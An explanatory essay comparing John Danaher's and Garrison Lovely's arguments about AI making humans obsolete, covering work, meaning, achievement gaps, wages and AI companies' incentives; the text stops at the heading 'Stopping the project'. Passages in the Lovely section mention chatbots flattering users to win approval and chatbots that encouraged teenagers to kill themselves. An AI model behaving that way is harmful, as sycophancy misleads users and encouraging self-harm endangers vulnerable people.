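# Human obsolescence: the arguments of John Danaher and Garrison Lovely

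## What it means to say that humans are becoming obsolete

Human obsolescence is the condition in which what people do no longer matters much to how things turn out. People could become obsolete without going extinct, just as a tool can still exist after something better or cheaper takes over its function. Writers who apply the word to people mean a population that is alive, perhaps even comfortable, but that nobody depends on any longer. They expect robots and, above all, artificial intelligence (AI) to bring this about.

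In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher (2019) takes farming as his first example. According to data he cites from the economist Max Roser, between 30 and 70 percent of people in Western European countries worked in agriculture in 1800, and fewer than 5 percent did by 2012. In the United States the share fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000. Productivity rose throughout, because a few people with machines could till, sow and harvest faster than many laborers. Fruit picking has been harder to automate because fruit bruises, but Danaher reports promising trials of apple-picking robots, helped by growers who bred shorter, wider trees that robots can pick more easily. Most of the people who left farming, however, found other work, at first in factories. Farming is therefore good evidence that machines can make people unnecessary in one occupation, but not that they can make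 people unnecessary altogether.

The general version of the idea has been around for some time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari speculated in 2015 about a "useless class" with nothing left to do in society. In *A World Without Work*, published the year after Danaher's book, the economist Daniel Susskind described machines taking over one task after another until there are more people than roles for them. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) places these alongside *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined people realizing by 2029 that they are obsolete.

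### The two books

Danaher, a legal philosopher, was a senior lecturer in law at the National University of Ireland, Galway, when Harvard University Press published his book *Automation and Utopia: Human Flourishing in a World without Work* in September 2019. In the book, he welcomes the end of paid work but warns that automation in the rest of life threatens meaning. He describes the book as largely a thought experiment, in which he supposes that obsolescence is inevitable and asks what follows for human value. But he knows from earlier conversations that people will not prepare for something they don't believe in, so he spends the first chapter trying to persuade them that obsolescence is already under way.

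That chapter begins with the sentence "Human obsolescence is imminent." Danaher defines obsolescence as "the process or condition of being no longer useful or used", and adds that people will stop controlling the fate of the planet and of their own species as they have in the recent past. He later softened this claim in the FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, telling the host, Luke Robert Mason, that he had received some criticism for the line and that it was "a little bit of rhetorical hyperbole." He said people would become neither extinct nor irrelevant to the future, and that "It just means that their activities will be less significant." Becoming less useful in certain fields is very different from losing control of the planet and the species' fate, and a history of shrinking farm employment is much better evidence for the first than for the second.

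In *Obsolete* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues that AI companies are racing to build machines that replace all human labor, an effort he calls the Obsoleting Project, and that the public should stop them. Lovely is a freelance journalist who has written cover stories for the left-wing magazines *The Nation* and *Jacobin*, and his newsletter on the economics and geopolitics of AI is also called *Obsolete*. OR Books and Nation Books published the book on September 29, 2026.

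The subtitle of Lovely's book *Obsolete* has changed, and so has its emphasis. Booksellers first listed the book with the subtitle *Power, Profit, and the Race for Machine Superintelligence*, for release on October 2, 2025, and then on November 26. The original description focused on the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and on how competition between companies and between great powers makes that risk worse. In April 2026, in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, Lovely announced a new subtitle, *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace You—and How to Stop It*, with copies in May and a wide release on June 23. Both dates were later pushed back, and "You" in the subtitle became "Us". Lovely still takes the danger of extinction seriously, but the replacement of labor is now the book's unifying idea.

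### Work, technological unemployment, AGI and superintelligence

Danaher uses the word "work" narrowly. Scripter quotes an early definition of his, "performance of a skill for economic reward". By this definition, a gardener is working when she tends a stranger's roses for wages but not when she tends her own, and a parent at home with a sick child is not working either. Danaher told the FUTURES Podcast that an unpaid intern does count as working, because she hopes the internship will lead to a paid job. Many people would object that caring for a child is clearly work. Danaher defines work narrowly because people will always exert themselves at something, so a "post-work" future would make no sense under a broad definition.

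Technological unemployment is the lasting loss of paid work because machines do it better or more cheaply. A bank clerk who loses her job to software but finds another within a few months is not technologically unemployed in this sense. Danaher uses "post-work future" to mean one in which a growing share of adults do not work for a living, though he does not expect everyone to end up without work. He told the FUTURES Podcast that the share is already between 30 and 40 percent in most Western European countries. He sets no exact threshold, but he thinks a society in which more than half of people did not work would be radically different from the present one.

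Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it similarly, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Lovely dislikes the term because it draws attention to whether the machine might have a mind like a human one, and away from what it might do. He prefers to think of a machine that "produces labor itself". He argues that a loom or a tractor replaces some labor but leaves the displaced worker other things to do, whereas a machine that could do any job would leave nothing to move on to. If he is right, the reassuring part of the history of farming, in which people who left the land found work in town, is no guide to what happens next. Patrick McKenzie, who interviewed Lovely for Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical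 obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, was not sure about the phrase, and said that the machine produces cognition. That is a fair correction for now, since much labor is physical.

Human obsolescence does not require superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An employer has reason to replace a bookkeeper with a machine that is no better at the job but costs less. Danaher's case does not even depend on AGI. He had in mind many narrow systems, each good at certain tasks. He suggested on the FUTURES Podcast that developers might train machines for new tasks faster than schools and employers can train people, since it takes 20 to 30 years to prepare a person for the workplace.

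### Economic, political and practical obsolescence

People can be obsolete in at least three senses, and a person may be obsolete in only one of them.

Someone is economically obsolete when nobody needs to pay for her labor. Farmhands became obsolete on farms, but towns still had paid work for them. In *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026), an excerpt from his book, Lovely considers what could happen if machines can substitute for human labor in every kind of work. He writes that the result could look like a worldwide game of musical chairs, in which people's position depends on whatever wealth they happened to have when their work "stopped being worth paying for". People who owned shares or land at that point could live on them, while those who had only a wage would need support from the state or from other people.

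People are politically obsolete when nobody in power needs their cooperation. Workers who strike can win concessions because the owner loses money until they come back, but an owner with machines that do the same job can wait as long as he likes. Lovely traces the wish for such machines back to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English inventor who designed forerunners of the computer and valued machinery as a check "against the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents." Workers can lose leverage well before they lose their jobs. Lovely cites allegations by Amazon employees that the company used software to monitor them and stifle union organizing. The same reasoning applies to governments, which have always needed large numbers of people to fight, administer and pay taxes.

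The last sense is practical, or existential: a person's actions make little difference to anything that matters. Christopher Webb gives an everyday example in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book. A software engineer friend of his has come to dread the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?", referring to Anthropic's AI model. His team might once have discussed a hard problem for over an hour, but now Claude returns an impressive solution within minutes. The friend has no objection to the solution, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer look to him as an authority and that he feels more or less interchangeable. He is not economically obsolete, because he still has his job, though he might reasonably worry about that too, since he can now hand the hardest part of it to a machine.

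The opposite case is just as common. A full-time parent earns nothing for work that matters enormously to her child. A pensioner may have no buyer for his labor, but politicians still want his vote. So a society where many people are outside paid work, such as the 30 to 40 percent that Danaher mentions, is not necessarily a society of obsolete people. Good evidence that people are obsolete in one sense may be no evidence that they are obsolete in another.

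Danaher argues that humans are becoming obsolete in the economic and practical senses. He thinks that machines can make people unnecessary at work, and he fears that elsewhere in life they "sever the link between human action and what happens in the world", as he told the FUTURES Podcast. He also touches on political power. In a summary of the book, he lists manipulation and domination among the threats that automation poses, but he presents them there as dangers to people's autonomy and does not discuss people's bargaining position.

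Lovely's case is mainly economic and political, about who gets paid and who has leverage over whom. Gregory Conti, a political scientist at Princeton, writes in *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, published in Compact, that Lovely shows AI leaders predicting a future with "no place for human excellence, or even real human action". Conti's phrase would fit Danaher's worries at least as well as Lovely's.

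### Forecast, judgment and prescription

Danaher and Lovely each make a forecast about whether machines will be able to replace people, a judgment about whether that would be good or bad, and a prescription for whether to hasten, steer or stop the change. A reader can accept one of these without accepting the others. Someone may expect AGI soon and dread it, or want it but not expect to live to see it. Someone who dreads it may still oppose a ban because they think it would fail.

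Danaher holds that work can be automated and that the trend toward obsolescence will probably continue. Lovely is more guarded than his subtitle suggests. His thesis, as he stated it to Complex Systems, is that the attempt to make people obsolete is happening and "might work". In his April announcement, he grants that people with seemingly equal credentials make opposite claims about the technology, and that not everyone in the Obsoleting Project believes it can succeed. His main reason for taking the project seriously is the unprecedented amount of money and effort going into it, which is strong evidence of what the companies intend but weaker evidence that they will succeed.

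The two also treat inevitability differently. Danaher asks readers to suppose that obsolescence is inevitable so that he can discuss questions about value. Lovely, in *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, denies that AGI is bound to arrive, as he must if he is to argue that people can stop it.

Their judgments differ in subject as well as tone. Danaher thinks the end of work would be good because work is bad for most people most of the time, but he regards automation outside work as a threat to well-being. He accepts that people without jobs would lose income as well as a source of meaning, but he told the FUTURES Podcast that his book's real goal was to examine the crisis of meaning. Lovely starts with income and ownership. He calls the Obsoleting Project "an inequality engine" that turns capital into other people's unemployment for the benefit of shareholders. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught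 Us Something We Should Already Know*, he also calls the race "democratically illegitimate". He argues that everyone should have a say in whether anyone builds such machines, because the effects would be irreversible and would fall on the whole species. A reader could accept this objection and still believe that the machines would do a great deal of good.

Danaher would hasten obsolescence at work and manage it carefully everywhere else. Outside work, he weighs merging with technology to stay relevant against leaving production to machines and living for games and other chosen pursuits, and he leans toward the games. Lovely wants to stop developing labor-replacing machines. He says he first looked, like many others, for milder proposals that would not get him dismissed as naive, but concluded that in trying to be taken seriously he was not being serious. In the essay on OpenAI, he writes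 that nobody should pursue these machines any further without "strong public buy-in and a scientific consensus on safety", which leaves open the possibility of resuming once both exist. He does not want to get rid of AI altogether. He thinks deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, is incredible, but that the wrong people are pointing it at the wrong things.

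## Danaher: the end of work is welcome, but wider automation threatens meaning

Danaher reduces *Automation and Utopia* to four propositions: that society should hasten the automation of work, that automation outside work threatens human flourishing, that merging with machines (a "cyborg utopia") is a doubtful remedy, and that a life of games (a "virtual utopia") is a better one. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, a book chapter from the same year, Danaher (2019) calls the tension between the first two a paradox, because machines capable of ending work may also spoil what people hoped to do with their freedom.

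### The case against work

Danaher objects to the institutions around work, such as labor markets and employment law. He argues that employers can dominate workers arbitrarily, that jobs are becoming more fragmented and less secure, and that the rewards are unequal and unfair. Work also takes over people's time and thoughts, because so much of what they do is meant to keep them employable or prove that they are productive. When workers say they are content, Danaher would rather take them at their word, unlike some anti-work writers, who argue that these workers have absorbed an ideology that hides their misery from them.

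Danaher also points to workers' dissatisfaction. In a talk posted on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), he cited a 2013 Gallup survey to show that only 13 percent of workers enjoy what they do. The book uses a later Gallup figure, that 15 percent of workers worldwide are "engaged" by their work. In his review of the book, *What are we going to do?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019), John Fanning thinks Danaher relies on this too heavily, since such surveys force a single answer to a very complicated question. Fanning is right, because someone who is not "engaged" may still like her job well enough and may prefer it to having none.

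Danaher doubts that reform would fix any of this, because he sees work as a collective action problem. It usually makes sense for an individual to take a job and compete to keep it, but when everyone does so, the resulting pattern of employment harms the majority, and no worker can change it alone. He also thinks technology is making this pattern worse. Software lets employers watch workers more closely and split jobs into insecure pieces, while automation often benefits a few highly skilled people and harms the rest.

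This explains why a worker cannot fix work alone, but it does not show that workers could not fix it together through unions and legal limits on working hours, which are collective answers to this kind of problem. Danaher grants that anyone who doubts that life would be better without work has a natural reason to slow automation down and reform work from within. His case therefore depends heavily on what he calls the opportunity cost thesis, the claim that people free of economic pressure could flourish in ways they currently cannot. He assumes that a basic income or something similar would keep them from destitution, and largely sets aside how society would share out the wealth.

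An income would not replace everything that people get from a job. In the 2016 talk, Danaher took a list of four other goods from the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog: excellence at a skill, contribution to society, community and recognition. He replied that work is the main place to find these only because most people have to spend so much of their lives there. An unpaid choir, for example, can offer excellence, community and recognition. Contribution is harder to find outside work, because other people must still need something from the contributor.

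### Severance

Danaher's name for that difficulty is severance: automation cuts the link between human effort and valuable results. He set out the argument in a 2017 paper on life without work, which the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2017), in *John Danaher on Technological Unemployment and the Meaning of Life*, summarizes and criticizes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A life is meaningful to the extent that the person living it brings about objectively valuable things, such as moral good, knowledge and beauty.
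2. A person brings something about only if her own activity makes a significant difference to it.
3. Machines that could make most paid work unnecessary would also outdo people at much of the unpaid pursuit of knowledge and moral good.
4. Where machines do much better, human effort makes little difference to the result.
5. So a world without work would deprive people of much of what makes life meaningful, unless they could restore the link.

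The first premise rules out the reply that people will be fine as long as they feel fulfilled. Danaher shares the common intuition that Sisyphus, whom the gods made roll a boulder uphill forever, would not have a meaningful life even if he enjoyed it. To support the third premise, he points to science that depends on algorithms to process large datasets. He told the physicist Sean Carroll (2020) about Adam and Eve, robots at the University of Aberystwyth that form hypotheses and run their own experiments to test them. His examples from morality include machines that calculate how to distribute donated organs. Art is a partial exception, since it is less clear that automation produces better art.

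The fourth step is the weakest. A machine can outperform a person without making the person's effort useless. A second-rate researcher can still discover things if the best ones are busy elsewhere, so severance requires machines that are plentiful and cheap as well as superior. Some good deeds also depend on who does them. A dying man may want his sister at his bedside even if an attentive robot is available. Danaher's partial answer is that even a machine that only assists people can make a task so easy that finishing it means less.

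Hauskeller disputes the first premise instead. He argues that if meaning depended on solving humanity's most pressing problems, few lives would have any. People also find meaning in things they did not make, such as another person's book or a landscape, so he thinks they could also find it in the achievements of machines. He adds that the lives of the leisured rich and pensioners seem no less meaningful than anyone else's.

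The point about books is a good one, and it suggests that severance would leave life with less meaning, not none. Danaher himself called such a life "impoverished" in 2017. But the comparison with the leisured rich does not address his worry that automation will sever people's efforts from their results. A rich woman without a job can still found a hospital that treats patients who would otherwise have gone without care.

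### Attention, opacity, autonomy and moral patiency

Severance is one of five threats in the book. Automating technologies also capture people's attention and make the world opaque by handing decisions to systems that few people understand. Danaher expects a new age of "techno-superstition". For example, a musician who cannot find out how a streaming service picks songs may start following rumors about what gets a song picked. Companies can also use these technologies to undermine people's autonomy, by watching them and nudging them toward choices that suit the companies. Danaher makes much the same complaint about employers, so someone who leaves work to escape domination may face it again through her phone.

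The last threat Danaher describes is that people will become moral patients, who receive benefits or harms, rather than agents, who bring them about. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, he illustrates this with the passengers in the film *WALL-E*, who sit in motorized chairs while kindly robots feed and entertain them. Unlike a severed person, who may try as hard as ever and accomplish little, a patient has stopped trying. Danaher expects every human adult to remain both an agent and a patient, but he thinks agency is something like a muscle, which weakens without exercise. Since liberal democracies presuppose citizens who are able and willing to take responsibility for what they do, he considers this a danger to civilization as a whole.

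Berman Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher needs to support two assumptions: that AI will otherwise be friendly rather than destroy people, and that most people will give in to the temptation to over-rely on it. The first demand is not a serious problem for Danaher, since a hostile AI would only make matters worse. The second is harder to meet, because *WALL-E* illustrates what over-reliance could look like but is not evidence about how people will behave.

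### The achievement gap

The severance argument is about a distant future in which machines have taken over most things. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) apply similar reasoning to people who still have jobs. They begin with Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of the board game Go, who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that even becoming number one would no longer put him at the top.

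They judge an achievement by four factors, none of which is decisive alone. The first is the value of the output, though a neutral result can still count, as Lee's victories did. The second is the person's causal contribution, which has to be significant and not just lucky, so someone who wins the lottery has not achieved her wealth. The third is how much effort, time, attention or stress the achievement involved. A professional may find a marathon easier than an amateur does, but her years of training count too. The fourth is whether the person acted voluntarily. Giving away a fortune at gunpoint deserves less credit than giving it freely, although a person who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

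An achievement gap is a part of working life where people can no longer achieve something because a machine does it. Workers who lose their jobs to machines also lose the achievements that went with them, but Danaher and Nyholm focus more on workers who stay on. Some maintain the machines and resemble a band's road crew, whose work matters but is not the performance. Others follow a machine's instructions, like Amazon warehouse workers whose routes are planned by an algorithm. Supervisors, who design the product and let machines make it, keep the most opportunity for achievement, but even they can lose some of it. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, could not take credit for its particular moves, some of which surprised them.

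The software engineer in Jacobin, whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't just give the problem to Claude, is a good test of the four factors. The solution is as valuable to his company as ever, but he now produces little more than a description of the problem. His causal contribution is also smaller, because a colleague could probably have typed in the same description and received a similar answer. He spends a few minutes on the problem, where he might once have spent an hour in difficult discussion. His years of training may still count, like the runner's, but only if he uses them to frame the problem well or catch a mistake in Claude's answer.

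Voluntariness is harder to judge. His company has adopted an "AI-first approach", and his colleagues' repeated question puts pressure on him, even if nobody forbids him to work the problem out himself. Danaher and Nyholm give voluntariness little weight in their case against automation, because people can achieve things they did not freely choose to do, as the runner at gunpoint does.

So the engineer has suffered an achievement gap on three of the four factors, even though he nominally supervises the machine. But in Jacobin's account, his complaint is that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority, which is a loss of recognition rather than achievement. If they admired him for his skill with Claude, he might feel much better without having achieved any more.

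In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* (2021), Daniel Tigard accepts that automation threatens achievement and that the threat calls for a policy response, but he denies that there are any "achievement gaps". Danaher and Nyholm had presented these as the reverse of responsibility gaps, which are supposed to arise when a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* explains why Tigard doubts that responsibility gaps exist. If the harm can be traced to a human being, that person can take the blame; otherwise it would not be fitting to blame anyone, so nothing is missing. Similarly, if Claude solves the problem and the engineer deserves no praise, nobody has withheld praise he was due, although he has missed an opportunity. Tigard's objection therefore counts against the comparison with blame but does not answer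 the worry about lost opportunities.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, raises a stronger objection. He distinguishes a weak thesis, that automation will close off some achievements, from a strong one, that it will leave fewer achievements at work overall. The weak thesis is easy to accept and not very alarming, because new achievements might make up for the lost ones. Danaher and Nyholm do not provide the evidence the strong thesis needs, that new achievements will not make up for the loss.

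Scripter describes two ways automation could add achievements. In what he calls achievement spread, a machine takes over a subordinate task, which helps less skilled people reach a more important goal. A rural doctor with diagnostic software may lose the achievement of spotting a rare cancer unaided, but save patients who would otherwise have died. In an achievement swap, the machine frees people for other demanding tasks. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had relieved his profession of difficult, tedious calculation and left more time for difficult but enjoyable modeling. Scripter doubts that choosing their own routes between shelves was ever much of an achievement for the warehouse workers, and thinks they have lost autonomy instead.

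For the engineer, a swap would mean spending the saved hour on a harder problem, but his colleagues could ask the same question about that problem. A swap works only while there are still demanding tasks that people do better than machines, and Scripter doesn't predict how long that will last. His examples therefore weaken the strong thesis as a claim about work today, but they weaken Danaher's long-term forecast much less. Even a favorable count might not settle the matter, since Scripter argued in 2026 that people cannot simply replace lost meaning with new meaning.

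If the paper is about a period of transition, Danaher can consistently regret the loss of achievement at work while wanting work to end. People who have to work anyway are better off if they can achieve something there, so automation that removes the achievement but leaves the job makes work worse, as the book claims. Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies within the workplace, such as letting furniture workers carve their own designs into machine-made tables. But they write that finding achievement elsewhere, in hobbies, sport, art or family projects, may be the ultimate solution.

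The introduction to Danaher's later article, *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, describes the threat of mass unemployment as greatly exaggerated. This forecast is also hard to reconcile with his book's case for preparing for a world without work. If jobs survive but become less meaningful, people will need better work at least as urgently as a better life without it.

### The cyborg utopia

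The cyborg utopia would repair the severed link by making people more like machines. Danaher preferred this solution in 2017. Brain-computer interfaces and other implants could enhance people's abilities enough to let them keep making discoveries and helping others, instead of watching machines do it. The book adds other attractions, including longer lives, new kinds of art and science, and space exploration.

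By 2019 Danaher ranked enhancement lower. He thought the technology might arrive too late to prevent severance, or never, and would make people very dependent on machines. His other objection follows from his first proposition. If enhancement kept people useful, it might "suck us back into the world of work". A clerk with a brain implant could compete with software for her old job, and her employer might then expect all the other clerks to get implants too. This would be the same collective action problem as before. The objection depends on the case against work, so someone who thinks reform could make work decent has less reason to fear a technology that would preserve it.

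Hauskeller instead doubts that a merged person would find much meaning in the results. He argues that the understanding people value is more than correct and efficient information processing. If an implant did the engineer's reasoning for him, he would be physically closer to its solution than he is to Claude's, but it is not obvious that he would have achieved it himself.

### The virtual utopia

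In Danaher's preferred future, what people do would no longer be linked to large results. Machines would pursue scientific knowledge and relieve suffering, and people would devote themselves to family, friends and games. He takes his account of games from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined them as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game has a goal, rules that forbid the most efficient means of reaching it, and players who accept those rules for the sake of playing. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole would not be playing golf. Suits imagined a world in which machines could supply anything at the flick of a switch. Someone there who chose to build a house by hand would be playing a game, because a machine could have supplied the house.

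Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose. Without this condition, a pointless office job might count as a game, even though the person doing it needs the money. His virtual utopia could include carpentry and chess, and does not require a headset. He expects crafts to thrive in it, because a furniture maker who doesn't have to sell anything can spend as long as she likes on a joint.

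Danaher insists that what people achieve in games is real, as are the skills they develop, the friendships they form and the frustration they feel. The four factors of achievement in his paper with Nyholm mostly support him. A chess player's victory depends on her own moves, takes years of practice and is voluntary. It lacks only a valuable output, and under the paper's account an achievement can have a neutral outcome.

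Lee Sedol is a difficult case for this view because the achievement that a machine spoiled for him was in a game. Danaher could answer that Lee was a professional whose status depended on being the best, and that a game is worth playing for its own sake. People still play chess decades after a computer first beat a world champion. But then the virtual utopia would suit people who love playing better than people who need to be the best at something.

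The harder objection comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine. In 1974 Nozick imagined a device that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were. In the 2016 talk, Danaher borrowed another of Nozick's ideas, a utopia in which people create and join whatever worlds suit them, and suggested that virtual reality could provide it, though he admitted that Nozick would not agree.

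Danaher answers the charge that life in a virtual utopia would be an illusion by insisting that skills and relationships in games are real. Someone in Nozick's machine who believes she has won a chess tournament has not played anyone, whereas someone who wins one online has beaten real opponents. Danaher also argues in the book that much of what people call reality is already virtual, and that much of what they call virtual is real. This meets the charge of illusion, but it does less for someone who wants to cure a disease. She could master a game about curing diseases, and her skill would be real, but no patient would get better.

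Danaher would tell her that people may have a moral obligation to step aside. If self-driving cars were safer, it would be wrong to insist on driving and put others at risk, and the same could be true of medicine if machines were better at it. This is a strong reason to let the machines do the research, but it does not make the game an equal substitute. In 2017 he thought that a life of games and art looked poorer than one that also contributed to knowledge and moral good. By 2019 he was unsure, because human goods are too varied to rank neatly.

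In his talk, he also warned that people can retreat into virtual worlds only while the real world's political, social and technical institutions remain stable. He feared that the technology behind virtual worlds was already destabilizing those institutions.

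## Lovely: AI companies are racing to build machines that replace all labor

Danaher treats automation as a trend that societies can hasten or manage, while Lovely treats it as a project run by companies that could be building something else. Lovely told Complex Systems that a tiny group of people is trying to make everyone obsolete. He said almost nobody wants that to happen, but people are letting it happen because they don't know about the effort, don't think it will work or don't think anyone can stop it. He argued that it might work, and that people can and should stop it.

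The claim that almost nobody wants this needs qualifying. Nearly everyone would object to losing their income and influence. But Danaher would welcome machines that took over people's jobs, provided people still had something to live on, and plenty of tired workers might agree. Lovely told the podcast that AI users tend to tell pollsters that it improves their own lives but that they dislike its effect on the world. Their answers show unease about today's products, which is different from opposition to machines that do all the work.

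Besides the money going into the project, Lovely cites the speed of progress as a reason to think it might work. Deep learning started to work well in 2012, so he imagines it as a child born that year, who could barely put a sentence together at six but was writing passable code at twelve. He asks what jobs will be left for actual children born in 2012 when they finish college in 2034. Patrick McKenzie, the podcast's host, who has spent his career in software and doesn't oppose the industry, described a similar change. He said companies once paid people $600,000 a year to be very good at writing code, and now the best software architects don't bother to look at the code their models write.

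According to Jacobin's review, Lovely sorts the people who argue about AGI into three camps. "Worriers" think AGI is possible and likely to be catastrophic. "Accelerationists" also think AGI can be built, and want it as soon as possible. "Critics" such as Emily Bender, who co-wrote a paper describing language models as "stochastic parrots", doubt that AGI is possible and regard most talk of it as hype. Lovely calls himself a "reformer". Reformers think AI's present harms, such as chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, have the same causes as its possible catastrophes, namely competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability.

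This is a sensible way to build a coalition, since a critic and a worrier can both support tighter control of the companies. It works less well for Lovely's main demand, because someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to campaign against building it.

### A machine that produces labor

Lovely describes AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself" to explain why investors want it so much. People take a long time to raise and educate, and they need food and shelter. A company that wants to double its output today usually has to find more workers at some point, however many looms or tractors it buys. If it could buy machines that did everything its workers do, it would need only money to expand.

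Lovely's evidence that AI companies intend to replace all labor is what they say, especially OpenAI's definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous" system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". Defining what a system can do is not quite planning to dismiss workers, and the definition covers most work rather than all of it. But high autonomy is hard to reconcile with a tool that only helps people do their jobs. Lovely expects the companies to reply that AI will augment workers or that people will find new jobs, and he thinks their stated goal leaves little room for either.

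McKenzie's objection that the machine produces cognition rather than labor itself is important. When he made a video game, AI models wrote nearly all the code, but he still made many of the important engineering decisions, and he found the models poor at judging whether the game was fun. A plumber might even benefit from AI advice, because it could help her with a difficult boiler and she would still be needed to fit the part. Lovely's description will be accurate only if the machines can also make the remaining decisions and, with robots, do the physical work.

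### What would happen to wages

Lovely told Complex Systems that if capital can substitute for labor, "output goes to the moon and wages crater", although he added that it would not be quite that simple. A made-up example shows how both could happen. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour, and a machine can do an hour of her work equally well for $4. Her employer can get the same accounts for a tenth of the price, so he has no reason to pay her more than $4 an hour. She is as skilled as before and her accounts are as useful, but her pay depends on the cost of replacing her.

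More generally, if a machine costs *p* an hour and needs *m* hours to do what a person does in one, no employer needs to pay that person more than *p* × *m* an hour. Here *p* is $4 and *m* is 1.

The usual reply is comparative advantage: leaving a task to someone who is worse at it can make economic sense if the better worker has something more valuable to do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary. Machines are scarce too, because they need chips and electricity. If drug companies will pay $60 for an hour of machine time, *p* is $60, whatever the machine costs to run. The bookkeeper's employer would have to outbid the drug companies to replace her, so he is better off keeping her at $40.

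This protects her only while machine time stays expensive. If companies can charge $60 for an hour of machine time that costs them $4 to provide, they will build more machines, and the price will fall toward $4. She could still find work then, because someone would still pay for her accounts. But a 40-hour week would pay her $160, and $4 an hour is below the legal minimum in most rich countries, so hiring her might be illegal. Horses could still pull carts after trucks arrived, but hauling soon earned less than the cost of their feed. Comparative advantage gives people good reason to expect some useful work, but it does not guarantee a living wage.

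Lower prices could soften the fall in pay. If machines made everything ten times cheaper, $4 would buy what $40 used to buy. But machines cannot make more land, and data centers compete with households for electricity, so rent and power bills might fall much less than the price of bookkeeping. In addition, the limit on pay applies only where a machine is a true substitute. People who want a human nurse or priest will have to pay what a human charges, though former bookkeepers would compete for those jobs too.

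### Why the race continues

The wage example also shows the profit motive, since the $36 an hour the bookkeeper loses goes to her employer, his customers or the company that sells the machine. In the book's extract in Jacobin, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, tells Lovely that the chief executives he talks to will automate jobs "as fast as they possibly can". Lovely also cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers, in which over 40 percent planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. The Forum headlined those results with 78 million new job opportunities by 2030, so the survey is better evidence that employers want to automate than that work will run out.

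Lovely thinks employers want control as well as savings, which is why he goes back to Babbage. Babbage supported the abolition of slavery in Britain's West Indian colonies, which came in 1833. In the decades before, the empire depended more and more on free industrial workers, who were inclined to rebel, and its capitalists wondered how to get enough work out of them. Babbage proposed watching them closely and dividing their work into standard, measurable tasks, as a step toward automating it altogether. Lovely takes this account from Meredith Whittaker, an AI scholar who helped lead a 2018 walkout at Google. In *Origin Stories*, she argues that Babbage's ideas about disciplining workers are inseparable from the calculating engines he tried to build. She traces similar methods to plantations, whose management guides circulated among British capitalists.

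Babbage's motives are weak evidence of what motivates people who run AI companies now. Lovely's modern examples support his argument better. Wendy Taylor, an Amazon packer, told *The Guardian* that the company's monitoring made her feel as if she were in prison. Seema Patel, a lecturer at Stanford Law School, said that AI lets an employer discipline hundreds of thousands of workers in a way no group of human managers could. An employer who values such control might buy machines even if they didn't save money.

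The last motive is rivalry between states. Each government may fear that a rival will build the machine first, and its fear gives the rival a reason to hurry too. Lovely calls the result a "self-fulfilling race to the bottom", and says that people often invoke foreign adversaries cynically. Sincere fear can also drive the race, since two governments that would both prefer to stop may carry on because neither can be sure that the other will stop.

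Lovely also thinks the race will get harder to stop. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, a post about an earlier article, he argues that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence by then. Unplugging it, as people often suggest, might be harder, he says, than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange.

### The Alignment Polycrisis

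AI safety researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Lovely thinks this leaves out much of what could go wrong, and proposes an "Alignment Polycrisis" with four layers:

- The technical layer is getting machines to do what their makers want.
- The normative layer is wanting the right things in the first place.
- The economic layer is that unregulated companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete.
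- The geopolitical layer is that fear of foreign rivals drives governments and companies to cut corners.

Flattery is a good example of the economic layer. A company has much less reason to stop its chatbot from flattering customers than from insulting them. McKenzie remarked that people like AI products partly because the products are sycophantic, and that flattery seems to be one way to earn a thumbs-up. Even a company that knew how to make a more honest chatbot might decide not to sell it.

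Lovely concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for dealing with the dangers of the Obsoleting Project. It is not sufficient because a perfectly obedient machine could still do the bookkeeper's job for $4, and a dictator could use one as easily as anyone else. It is not necessary because people could avoid the dangers by not building the machines. Solving alignment might also speed up the race, since a company with a reliable machine would have a better product and one less reason to hesitate.

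Technical research is still worthwhile, because an obedient machine that puts people out of work is better than a disobedient one that kills them. Lovely also overstates how narrow AI safety is. For example, competition between the United States and China drives much of the plot of *AI 2027*, the forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, who are among the best-known people worried about AI. Lovely's more original point is that alignment could succeed completely and most people could still end up poor.

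### Stopping the project

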